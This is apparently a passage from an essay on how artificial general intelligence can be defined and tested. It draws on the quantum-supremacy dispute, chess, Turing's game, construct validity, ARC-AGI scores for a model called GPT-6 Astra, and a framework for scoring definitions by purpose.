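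In 2019 Google announced that its Sycamore processor had crossed the threshold. The processor ran a randomly chosen sequence of operations on 53 qubits and then measured them, producing a string of 53 zeros and ones. Some strings are more likely than others, and the task was to produce a million strings with roughly the right probabilities. In *Quantum Supremacy using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, Arute, Arya and colleagues (2019) reported that this took 200 seconds and estimated that a leading supercomputer would need 10,000 years. The task was useless, but Preskill wrote in Quanta Magazine's *Why I Called It ‘Quantum Supremacy’* (2019) that the term had never required the tasks to be useful.

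IBM, which was building its own quantum computers, disputed the 10,000 years. Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, calculated that the supercomputer could do the job in about two and a half days if it used its disks as well as its memory. They didn't run the simulation, and LaRose (2024), in *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage*, found that nobody had in the following five years. But IBM's *On “quantum supremacy”* quoted Preskill's definition without rejecting it, and argued that Google hadn't met it because a classical computer could do the task.

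IBM's estimate exposed an ambiguity in Preskill's wording. Two and a half days is still about a thousand times as long as 200 seconds, so the claim survives if supremacy means winning by an enormous margin. But IBM's estimate defeats the claim if supremacy means doing what a classical computer can't do at all in practice. Preskill's own explanation supports both readings. He wrote of things that classical computers can't do, but he also preferred "supremacy" to "advantage" because even a horse that wins by a nose has an advantage.

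Better classical methods then made the choice of reading unimportant for Sycamore. Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, did the task in about 15 hours with 512 graphics processors. Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, used 1,432 processors to produce three million strings in 86 seconds, while Sycamore had taken 600 seconds. The processors used about three times as much electricity as Sycamore needed for cooling, but Google's claim had been about time.

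Hangleiter (2026) argues in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* that later quantum computers have crossed the threshold. Researchers have repeated the experiment with up to 98 qubits and far fewer errors, and classical computers have matched only the 2019 version. When he asked colleagues informally, fewer than half believed that anyone had achieved quantum advantage, and he thinks many of them had stopped following the subject after Google's claim was challenged. In September 2026 a team used 61 qubits of an IBM processor to produce a million strings in 19 seconds, and estimated that a supercomputer would need 110 years to do the same. As 凤凰网's *IBM量子处理器仅用19秒完成百万次采样，挑战超级计算机110年任务* (2026) points out, that estimate assumes one particular classical method, so it could shrink as Google's did.

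Through all this, the definition has changed much less than the verdicts. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) still defines the term essentially as Preskill did, as a demonstration that a quantum device can do something infeasible for classical computers. The meaning has drifted somewhat since people began to prefer the milder phrase "quantum advantage". LaRose notes that some authors reserve that phrase for useful tasks, and IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* (July 2026) also requires that researchers be able to rigorously validate the result.

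Preskill's definition contained no number, so a number isn't essential. It helped that the two sides disagreed about how long a computer would take, which somebody could find out by running one. In the argument about Astra, by contrast, Brockman announced the "AGI era" without specifying a definition, so it isn't clear which experiment would prove him wrong.

Another difficulty does carry over to AGI. Hangleiter requires that no classical machine can do the task "at the time", and he admits that this condition is "inherently vague", because it depends on how long we give people to try. Sycamore may have met it in 2019 and failed it by 2024, although the experiment hadn't changed. The Charter's definition has the same difficulty because it compares machines with humans. A system that outperforms today's accountants might not outperform accountants who have had five years to learn to use better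 software, and it would then stop being AGI even if its own performance hadn't declined.

### Whether definitions of AGI will converge

Church and Turing began from different ideas and arrived at the same functions. Definitions of AGI have so far not converged like this. They are not equivalent, because the forgetful office machine meets some of them and fails others. They also don't seem to be getting closer. Legg and Hutter published their formula in 2007, and neither the 2023 grid nor the 2025 list of ten areas is a step towards it.

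It may be too early to expect a precise definition of AGI, because perhaps nobody has yet asked a question that requires one. People followed rules for calculating for more than two thousand years before anyone needed to define what such a rule was. That need arose from a problem posed in 1928, when David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine whether any given sentence of logic is valid. Everyone would have recognised such a procedure without a definition, but Church and Turing had to define exactly what counts as a procedure to prove that none exists. Similarly, a sufficiently impressive machine might persuade everyone that it is AGI without a definition, but a proof that some type of machine could never be AGI would need one.

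This is a fair reply, but it assumes that people are trying to define the same thing. The logicians of the 1930s agreed about nearly every example, so all of them would have considered a definition that left out Ackermann's function wrong. Chollet and OpenAI disagree about the examples, and if they are defining different concepts, like Carnap's two concepts of probability, their definitions won't converge with more time.

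Convergence might be more likely within each group. If several researchers who care about learning independently devised measures that agreed with each other across very different machines, that would be some evidence that they had found something real, even if economists kept measuring paid work.

Machines might also improve until the differences between the definitions stop mattering in practice. A system that did nearly all paid work better than people, learned new trades as quickly as they do and remembered what it learned would satisfy most of the definitions. Supporters of those definitions could then agree that it was AGI, even if they still disagreed about whether Astra had been.

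## Can test results count against a definition?

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI, we would have to test a machine to find out whether it qualified. People also use test results to argue about the definitions themselves. When a machine passes a test that seemed to require general intelligence and then fails at something easy, one person may conclude that AGI has arrived and another that the definition was bad. Neither conclusion follows until we know how the test is related to the definition.

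Suppose you define AGI as a machine that can learn any skill a person can learn, about as fast as a person. You then write some unfamiliar picture puzzles and claim that a machine meets your definition if, and only if, it scores 90 per cent or more. You also predict that nobody will build a machine that scores 90 per cent without building a general intelligence. You now have a definition, a claim about what the puzzles measure, and a prediction about what engineers can build.

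If a company builds a program that solves the puzzles and does nothing else, a high score doesn't show what you predicted it would. A low score can mislead too. A blind lawyer would score nothing on picture puzzles, but you would hardly say that she can't learn. Neither result counts against your definition. You even rely on it when you explain that the program, despite its high score, isn't AGI because it can't learn other skills.

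If you had instead defined AGI as scoring 90 per cent on the puzzles, you would have given an operational definition, which states a test whose result settles whether the term applies. Nobody could then show that the puzzles measure the wrong thing, because that score would be all "AGI" meant. Anyone who thought the narrow program wasn't AGI would have to reject the definition itself.

### Chess

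In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years after that forecast, in May 1997, by three and a half games to two and a half.

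The date was a smaller mistake than the idea that building a successful chess machine would mean reaching the core of human intellect. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second but could do nothing except play chess. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, explained that chess programs have some of the abilities of human players but depend on "the limited effective branching of the chess move tree". A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, few enough for a fast machine to look a long way ahead. A typical Go position allows about 250, so for some years Go looked like a better test. Then in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could play only Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

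Newell, Shaw and Simon had never defined intelligence as skill at chess, so Deep Blue's success didn't require them to change a definition. They knew that chess takes planning and judgement in people, and they supposed that a machine would need something similar. That was a reasonable guess in 1958, but Deep Blue showed that it was wrong.

Deep Blue was more of a problem for a popular definition of AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. It easily met that definition, so anyone who accepted the definition but didn't think Deep Blue was intelligent now had an actual counterexample. People could have imagined such a machine in 1958, but they might have doubted that anyone could build it.

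### Turing's game

In 1950 Turing wrote that the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He also did not want to answer it by surveying how people use the word "think". He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

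It isn't clear how Turing thought the imitation game was related to thinking. If he meant it as an operational definition, any machine that plays well enough thinks, and no further evidence could show otherwise. The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that the game is better understood as a source of evidence. An interrogator can use conversation to test many guesses about what a machine knows and can work out, so a good performance is a reason to believe the machine thinks, though further evidence could overturn that conclusion. Turing allowed that a machine might think so differently from us that it would play badly, which suggests he wasn't defining thought.

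In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, reported that a language model had passed the Turing test. Participants chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to act as a shy young person who used internet slang, participants chose it over the person 73 per cent of the time. Without those instructions, they chose it 36 per cent of the time. They chose ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, 23 per cent of the time.

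These figures support Moor. If the game defined thinking, GPT-4.5 would think only when somebody told it to act shy. The instructions changed how the model wrote, but it is hard to believe that they determined whether it was thinking.

However, the study doesn't refute the prediction that only a thinking machine could pass. To refute it, we would need some other reason to believe that GPT-4.5 doesn't think. We had such a reason with Deep Blue, which could only play chess. A language model can do so many things that people who accept the result still disagree about whether it thinks.

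### Correcting an error or moving the target

When a machine passes a famous test, some people always say that the test never measured intelligence, and others accuse them of changing their standard to exclude the machine. Either side can be right, depending on what standard the critics held before the result. Suppose two people both denied in 2025 that GPT-4.5 was intelligent. The first had written for years that intelligence is the ability to learn, and that five minutes of chat can't reveal much about it. The second had promised to call any machine that passed the test intelligent, and added the requirement of a body only after GPT-4.5 passed.

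Someone who discounts a machine's test result is correcting a mistake about the test if their earlier definition, together with what we know about how the machine passed, already gives a reason to discount it. If they have to add a condition, they are changing the definition. That can still be justified, but it needs a better reason than that a machine has met the old conditions. Applying the new condition to people helps to test it. For example, someone who now says that intelligence requires moving around in the world should explain whether they think a person paralysed since birth is intelligent.

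This method is easiest to apply when people write down their views in advance. The forum post *agi considered harmful*, written before the third ARC-AGI test came out, said that reaching human level on that test would be necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Its author could therefore refuse to call a machine AGI after it reached that level without contradicting the post.

The ARC-AGI tests are a harder case. Chollet published the first in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A system sees a few examples of coloured squares on a grid and has to complete the pattern. OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 per cent in December 2024, at its most expensive setting. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported that some researchers thought this was a breakthrough towards AGI, while others thought the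 test was flawed. José Hernández-Orallo, of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggested that the test might measure only how well a model recognises images. According to the article, some systems with enough computing power could also generate every possible answer and pick the best fit.

Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, has since released two harder tests. His 2019 definition already gave a reason to want a better test, because a program that tries every answer hasn't learned much. Releasing harder tests can look like moving the target each time a machine gets near it, but moving the target would have meant keeping the puzzles and adding a new requirement to the definition.

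### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to ask what a test score measures. You can check a test for pilots by seeing whether high scorers later fly well. A test of anxiety is harder to check, because no single observation settles how anxious somebody is. Psychologists call an attribute like this a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is meant to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out how researchers could investigate construct validity.

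They proposed starting from a theory of how the construct is related to other things. If anxious students are the ones whose palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, then students who score high on an anxiety test should sweat more. A good test should also fit many other expectations of this kind, which together make up what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. When an expectation fails, there are three possible explanations:

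- the test doesn't measure anxiety,
- the theory of anxiety is wrong, or
- somebody ran the experiment badly.

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning partly from its place in the theoretical network, so revising enough of the theory also changes what a term like "anxiety" means. One bad result never forces such a revision, because researchers can always blame the test or the experiment. But if ten careful tests of "learning new skills quickly" ranked the same machines in ten unrelated orders, researchers could reasonably suspect that quick learning isn't one ability in machines. The results would then count against a definition of AGI based on it.

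In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) recommends this approach for testing language models and compares it with two others. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this asks too much at present, because researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the location of Paris, rather than for general reasoning. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane asked instead whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben objects that this doesn't explain well enough what the test measures. He may be right about the practical choice, but Borsboom's account fits better with the idea that general intelligence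 is a real kind of thing. On Borsboom's account, no test can measure a machine's general intelligence if nothing in the machine corresponds to it.

Researchers look for several kinds of evidence, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists for AI. A test should cover the whole construct, not only the part that is easy to measure. Its scores should agree with some outside standard, and they should rise and fall with scores on related tests but not with scores on unrelated ones.

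Even many good test results can leave it unclear what a machine can do. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions, but under the first, an emerald first examined after that date should be green, and under the second, it should be blue.

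A model that answers a thousand legal questions correctly may be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering legal questions when it is given the relevant text. Another thousand questions of the same kind won't show which. Reynolds describes a case in which companies advertised their legal-research tools as free of made-up answers on the basis of how the tools were built. A later study found made-up answers in more than 17 per cent of queries.

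### The ten areas

Krakauer notes that people have mostly argued about general intelligence in AI without using the research on human testing. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues is an exception because it comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory of human abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the definition's ten areas to a list of sixteen broad human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that are mainly physical or sensory, such as smell and touch. The table gives the scores for each area out of ten.

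| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores show why a test that works for people may not work for machines. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation, so mathematics exams don't check for this. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Testing the areas separately reveals such gaps, which is an advantage of this definition over a single exam.

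The totals depend heavily on the weights. GPT-5 would score 50 per cent if the three kinds of memory counted double, and 66 per cent if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics did instead. The list of sixteen abilities treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5 would have scored 61 per cent over nine equally weighted areas. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the weights and the adaptation of human tests to machines are both discretionary.

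The weights don't affect the definition's threshold, because a machine scores 100 per cent only if it gets full marks in every area, whatever the weights are. They matter only if somebody uses the total to say how close a machine is to AGI. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to using the simple average for that purpose, because a strength in one area can hide a failure in another. It considers a range of averages, some of which penalise weak areas more severely. With the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, a machine that scored 57 per cent in every area would still get 57, but GPT-5 would get 0. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total can mislead, and recommend reporting the separate scores.

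Critics make a more serious objection, that a machine could score 100 per cent and still lack an ability that a child has. A model in 2025 might reorganise a programmer's code as instructed, then say it was a bad idea only when asked. A twelve-year-old would probably have objected before starting. Science News mentions a related ability, knowing when a problem isn't worth pursuing. The ten areas include planning and understanding other people's minds, but a machine could do well on short tests of both and still carry out a bad plan without objecting.

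Hendrycks and colleagues could add a task that tests whether a system objects to bad plans. By the method above, whether that would change the definition or only correct the test depends on which of their sentences is the definition. They define AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and such an adult does object to bad plans, so the new task would correct the test. But they also write that a score of 100 per cent "signifies AGI". If that is the definition, the new task would change it.

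The test could also reject a machine that deserved to pass. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want a machine to make up for a poor memory by searching documents, which they call a "capability contortion". But people also make up for poor memory by writing things down, and a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers is arguably using a strength to cover for a weakness. GPT-5 could do this during the test. It is hard to separate a machine's own abilities from its aids, especially if the machine consists of several programs that are useless on their own.

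The sample questions also have simpler problems. A model may be able to guess what is in a picture from the wording of the question, and some questions come from old exams that it probably saw in training. Hendrycks and colleagues have a good answer to this. They specified tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they advise testers to reword the questions and use the best tests available at the time.

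### GPT-6 Astra

Until 2026 most people who argued about such tests agreed that no machine had come close to passing all of them. Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, made the argument more practical. Its scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, drew the most attention. The test consists of turn-based games, all of which people can solve. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

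The lower score came from the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The higher one came from an adapter that also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long exchanges. The adapter affected the score more than the effort setting did. With the standard set-up, Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, while with the adapter it was above 98 per cent at both settings.

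Huxiu's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026) treats the lower score as closer to a measure of the model and the higher one as a measure of the whole system. That seems right, but it doesn't make the higher score unfair. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only their own notes would probably do worse at these games too. The score with the adapter may therefore be better for comparing a machine with ordinary people, as long as you remember that the model and the adapter together scored 99.9 per cent.

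ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did very well on efficiency, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. But the games are a small sample of human skills. The results fit the claim that Astra can learn anything a person can, but also the narrower claim that it can learn turn-based games with simple rules. ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had also cautioned that reaching the top of the scale wouldn't prove that a system was AGI.

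Marcus (2026) answered Brockman in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on the day of the release, calling the results impressive but not proof of AGI. He said the main unknown was how robust Astra's new abilities were, and he expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He also asked whether Astra could do any of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

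Marcus had published the tasks almost two years earlier, so he hadn't changed the target. But at least one task soon looked much closer to completion. Within days of the release, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had put the proof into a form a computer could check. The task requires doing this for arbitrary proofs, so one success doesn't complete it.

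Walsh offered to eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". To check this, somebody would first have to decide whether tying a shoelace counts, since Astra has no hands.

The AGI Society noted on 10 September that Brockman and Huang had named no definition, so it compared Astra against tests others had proposed, including Turing's game and a test in which a robot has to make coffee. Many of the comparisons were incomplete. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a stronger model.

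Astra's other scores were uneven. It got 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which Huxiu describes as closer to real office work. Overall rankings also disagreed. According to Pixel Magazine, the research group Epoch AI, which combines more than fifty tests, put Astra clearly first, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it level with Sol and ranked Claude Fable 5.1 above both. Each ranking depends on which tests its makers include, so neither can settle how generally capable Astra is. Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI, so he evidently didn't think it had already arrived.

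Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes a different test. Economists say that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real interest rates should rise. The usual reasoning is that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. This tests what investors believe about growth, and they could be wrong. Even if they are right, low interest rates are evidence against AGI only if AGI would make the economy grow very fast, which most definitions don't require.

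On 28 October the news site EconoTimes pointed out that it was still unclear whether Astra met the definition in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI hadn't published a result for Astra on GDPval, its test of paid professional work. That result would be far more relevant to the Charter than results from games, however many there were.

ARC Prize announced the results of its yearly competition on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter. Tufa Labs won the competition's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent, using a system that anyone can download and run offline. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the best competition score rose from 24.03 to 91.25 per cent in a year.

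The competition scores may be more informative about the tests than Astra's. If the winning systems can do little except such puzzles, which seems likely, their scores are strong evidence against the prediction that only a general intelligence could do well on the puzzles. Astra's result still has value because Astra also writes software and does mathematics, but the same score means less when it comes from a machine built for the test.

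### What an actual candidate changed

Before there was a serious candidate for AGI, people could compare most definitions only by applying them to imaginary machines. Now they can ask what each definition implies about Astra. The table uses the evidence available in the autumn of 2026. Its last row is a test rather than a definition, but Marcus and Brundage offered success at eight of their tasks as strong evidence of generality.

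| Standard | Evidence about Astra | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does things nobody directly trained it to do (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Models already did this in 2023 | Yes |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Emerging" | ChatGPT already had this grade in 2023 | Yes |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | No GDPval result, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench | Not shown |
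| Acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Very efficient at unfamiliar games, but these are a small sample of skills | Not shown |
| Scores 100 per cent across ten areas (Hendrycks and colleagues) | ARC-AGI-3 bears mainly on one area, reasoning | Not shown |
| Does eight of the ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Marcus knew of none that any AI had done by 3 September | Not in September |

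Astra clearly meets two of the standards, but models had already met both in 2023. Meeting them supports the claim that AGI exists, but not Brockman's suggestion that it may have begun with Astra. To defend that, he would need a definition that Astra meets and earlier models don't. ARC Prize's comes closest because the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 was so large, but he would still have to show that Astra can learn other skills as well as it learns games. Huxiu observes that people can check the claim "Astra is AGI" once somebody supplies a definition, while "we are in the AGI era" leaves much more room for interpretation.

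A candidate for AGI doesn't show which of these definitions is correct. To use Astra as a counterexample, you have to know already whether it is AGI, and that is what people disagree about. But a candidate can show someone that they didn't mean what they thought they meant. In 2024, according to Huxiu, Huang considered defining AGI as the ability to pass almost every exam that people have designed. Suppose a company director adopted that definition, then found that a model could pass nearly any exam but couldn't take over the accounts department. The director could accept that the model was AGI and that AGI was less useful than expected, or decide that the definition was wrong. The test results wouldn't settle that choice, but the director could no longer avoid it by assuming that any machine able to pass the exams could also do the job.

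## Useful for what purpose, and who decides?

Whether the director should keep the exam definition of AGI depends on its purpose. It has failed if it was supposed to show which departments a machine could run, but it may still be very good for settling a bet about when AGI would arrive, since anyone can check exam results.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (J. E. Aguilera Briones, Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, June 2026) distinguishes four purposes that a definition of AGI can serve: settling public claims, sharing a vocabulary, forecasting, and triggering precautions. A definition can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

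### Four purposes

Suppose a law applies to any company that has built AGI. Somebody has to decide whether a company has done so, and independent judges should reach the same answer. The law therefore needs a definition with a clear test that the company can't easily manipulate.

A definition that serves only as shared vocabulary can be much vaguer than one used in court. People who fund, build and study AI need to know only roughly what the others are talking about. Forecasters need a definition that lets them track progress toward AGI and check whether it has arrived, but it needn't make a good legal standard.

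A definition that triggers precautions has to work early, even if that means some false alarms. Suppose a precaution costs C if it turns out to be needless, and going without it costs L if the system turns out to be dangerous. If the probability of danger is p, the expected cost of a needless precaution is (1 − p)C, and the expected cost of doing nothing is pL. The precaution is worth taking when

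p > C / (C + L).

If L is 99 times C, a 1 per cent chance of danger is enough. But a company should not win a prize for building AGI when there is only a 1 per cent chance that it has.

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues would work quite well for settling public claims. It specifies which people to compare a machine with, fixes ten areas in advance, and requires full marks in all of them. But it would work very poorly as a warning of dangerous capabilities, a use Hendrycks and colleagues never proposed. A model that could help someone make a chemical weapon but stored no new memories could score at most 90 per cent, so a government waiting for 100 would not act. Lowering the threshold to 60 wouldn't help much, because the total doesn't show whether the dangerous skill is among the model's strengths.

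### Two wordings of a forecast

Experts in the 2023 survey forecast that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation (full automation of labour) by 2116. Both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would have them do, so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap.

If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The researchers put the chance that machines can do every task by 2047 at one half, so the chance of full automation by then should be at least as high. Perhaps "every task" made people think of separate pieces of work, while "occupation" made them think of everything a nurse or a manager has to deal with in a day. Someone reporting when experts expected AGI would have said in 24 years if they defined it by tasks, and in 93 years if they defined it by occupations.

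These forecasts are now out of date, including the 10 per cent chance that the researchers gave to the tasks milestone by 2027. But the gap is a good reason to ask the same people about the same event in different words before relying on a forecast.

Some forecasters use a different threshold, the ability to automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs that existed in 2025. Aguilera Briones groups it with the Charter's. Fixing the year keeps the list of jobs from changing, and allowing 10 per cent to remain means the threshold can be met even if a few occupations are hard to automate. However, it is hard to tell whether a machine could do a job that no employer has tried to automate, so this threshold would make a poor legal standard.

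### The principles behind *Levels of AGI*

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed six principles that any definition of AGI should follow. The principles are more useful for some purposes than others.

| Principle | Purpose it helps most | Purpose it can hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Judge what a system can do, not how it does it | Settling claims, because nobody agrees on how to test a machine for consciousness | Forecasting, if a system's method affects how it will handle unfamiliar work |
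| Require both breadth and performance | Sharing a vocabulary, because people can say which of the two they mean | Precautions, because a system may be dangerous in one field |
| Require thinking and learning, but not physical skills | Settling claims, because nobody has to build a robot first | Forecasting jobs, because many need hands |
| Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it | Precautions, which should come before release | Forecasting economic effects, which depend on use |
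| Test realistic tasks that people value | Forecasting, because the results should carry over to real work | Settling claims, because such tasks are often hard to score |
| Describe a path with several levels, not one endpoint | Sharing a vocabulary, and planning for different risks | Settling claims that need a yes or no |

The principle about use shows how two purposes can conflict. Morris and colleagues estimated that the image generator DALL-E 2 was at their "Expert" level because it drew better than most people. But most users couldn't write instructions that got the best out of it, so in practice it might have been only "Competent". The higher rating is more useful to someone worried about what a skilled forger could do with it, and the lower one to someone predicting what most customers will get.

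The grid is most useful as a vocabulary. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at "Emerging" and the Charter's at "Virtuoso", which requires a system to match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Someone who thinks ChatGPT was AGI and someone waiting for machines to replace most workers can say that they mean different levels. But the Charter doesn't mention the 99th percentile. A machine slightly better than the median worker would also outperform humans in one ordinary sense, and on that reading the Charter's definition would be closer to "Competent".

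Settling claims is harder, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't specify which tasks count towards generality or how many a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but probably below 100 per cent. They thought showing that a system had not reached a level would be easier, since a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. They wanted testers to keep adding new tasks, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. But a system might then pass in March and fail in June without having changed, which would be awkward if a law or a payment depended on the result.

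Morris and colleagues also matched risks to levels, placing job losses at "Expert" and many of the most extreme risks at "Virtuoso" and above. But a system's level depends on how well it performs most tasks. They warn that a system could be strong in chemical engineering before it was any good at ethical reasoning, so a system with a low overall level might already need strict precautions. AI companies' safety frameworks avoid this problem by testing for particular dangerous abilities.

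Other researchers have tried to add what the grid left out. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the grid treats generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general", and proposed five levels of generality for AI agents. A Google team returned to measurement in 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, because it thought a lack of evidence about progress was making it hard for policymakers to govern AI well.

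### Scoring definitions as public standards

Aguilera Briones wanted to judge definitions by how well they settle public claims, because legal duties and contractual rights can depend on a yes or no. The framework marks a definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **A usable test.** Competent people should be able to agree on the result, and it must be possible for a system to fail.
- **Breadth.** The definition should either fix a range of very different areas in advance or require success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for.
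- **A position on autonomy.** A definition may require a system to set its own goals or accept one that only answers prompts, but it has to specify which.
- **A comparison class.** "Better than a human" isn't enough without specifying which humans.
- **Stability over time.** Nobody should be able to change the rule after seeing the results, and old results should still make sense after a revision.

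Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the marks, since a total would hide where definitions differ. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from how it classifies systems, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. The audit gives no mark, because a definition isn't bad just because someone has an interest in it.

Aguilera Briones demonstrated the framework by applying it to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The table gives the marks for one example of each kind of definition and shows whether the claim holds under that definition.

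| Kind of definition and example | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison class | Stability | Are current systems AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks (a composite of common wordings) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if people accept the choice of tasks |
| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
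| Levels (*Levels of AGI*) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
| Psychological testing (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The framework also includes the view of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that no single definition is available or desirable. Because that view doesn't offer a threshold, it scores low on having a usable test and gets no other marks.

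Only the performance definition supported the claim. Aguilera Briones thinks the claim is persuasive partly because it borrows a demanding comparison and applies it loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues require a machine to match a well-educated adult in every area, including memory. The claim uses the same comparison but includes only the tasks on which the machine does better.

That observation is useful, but the result was almost guaranteed, because a claim about outperforming people on tasks will naturally satisfy a definition based on the same thing. Aguilera Briones also composed both the claim and the performance definition from many people's statements, so some of the definition's low marks may come from how it was put together. The definition in the *Nature* essay, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, would have been a fairer example and might have scored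 better on breadth.

Other people might also mark the definitions differently. *Levels of AGI* gets a high mark for breadth, but a strict judge could easily have given it a partial because Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, marked them and ran the demonstration alone, and admits that nobody knows whether independent judges would agree.

The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. The verdict on learning efficiency relied on the best ARC-AGI-2 competition score of 2025. The 2026 entries far exceeded that score, so it can no longer show that current systems aren't AGI. The last column would need redoing for GPT-6 Astra, but most of the marks wouldn't change because they depend on how each definition is worded.

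### Whether any result can refute a definition

In explaining what a usable test is, Aguilera Briones writes that definitions "are not empirical hypotheses and no result refutes them". This is true of stipulated definitions, such as those in a law or contract.

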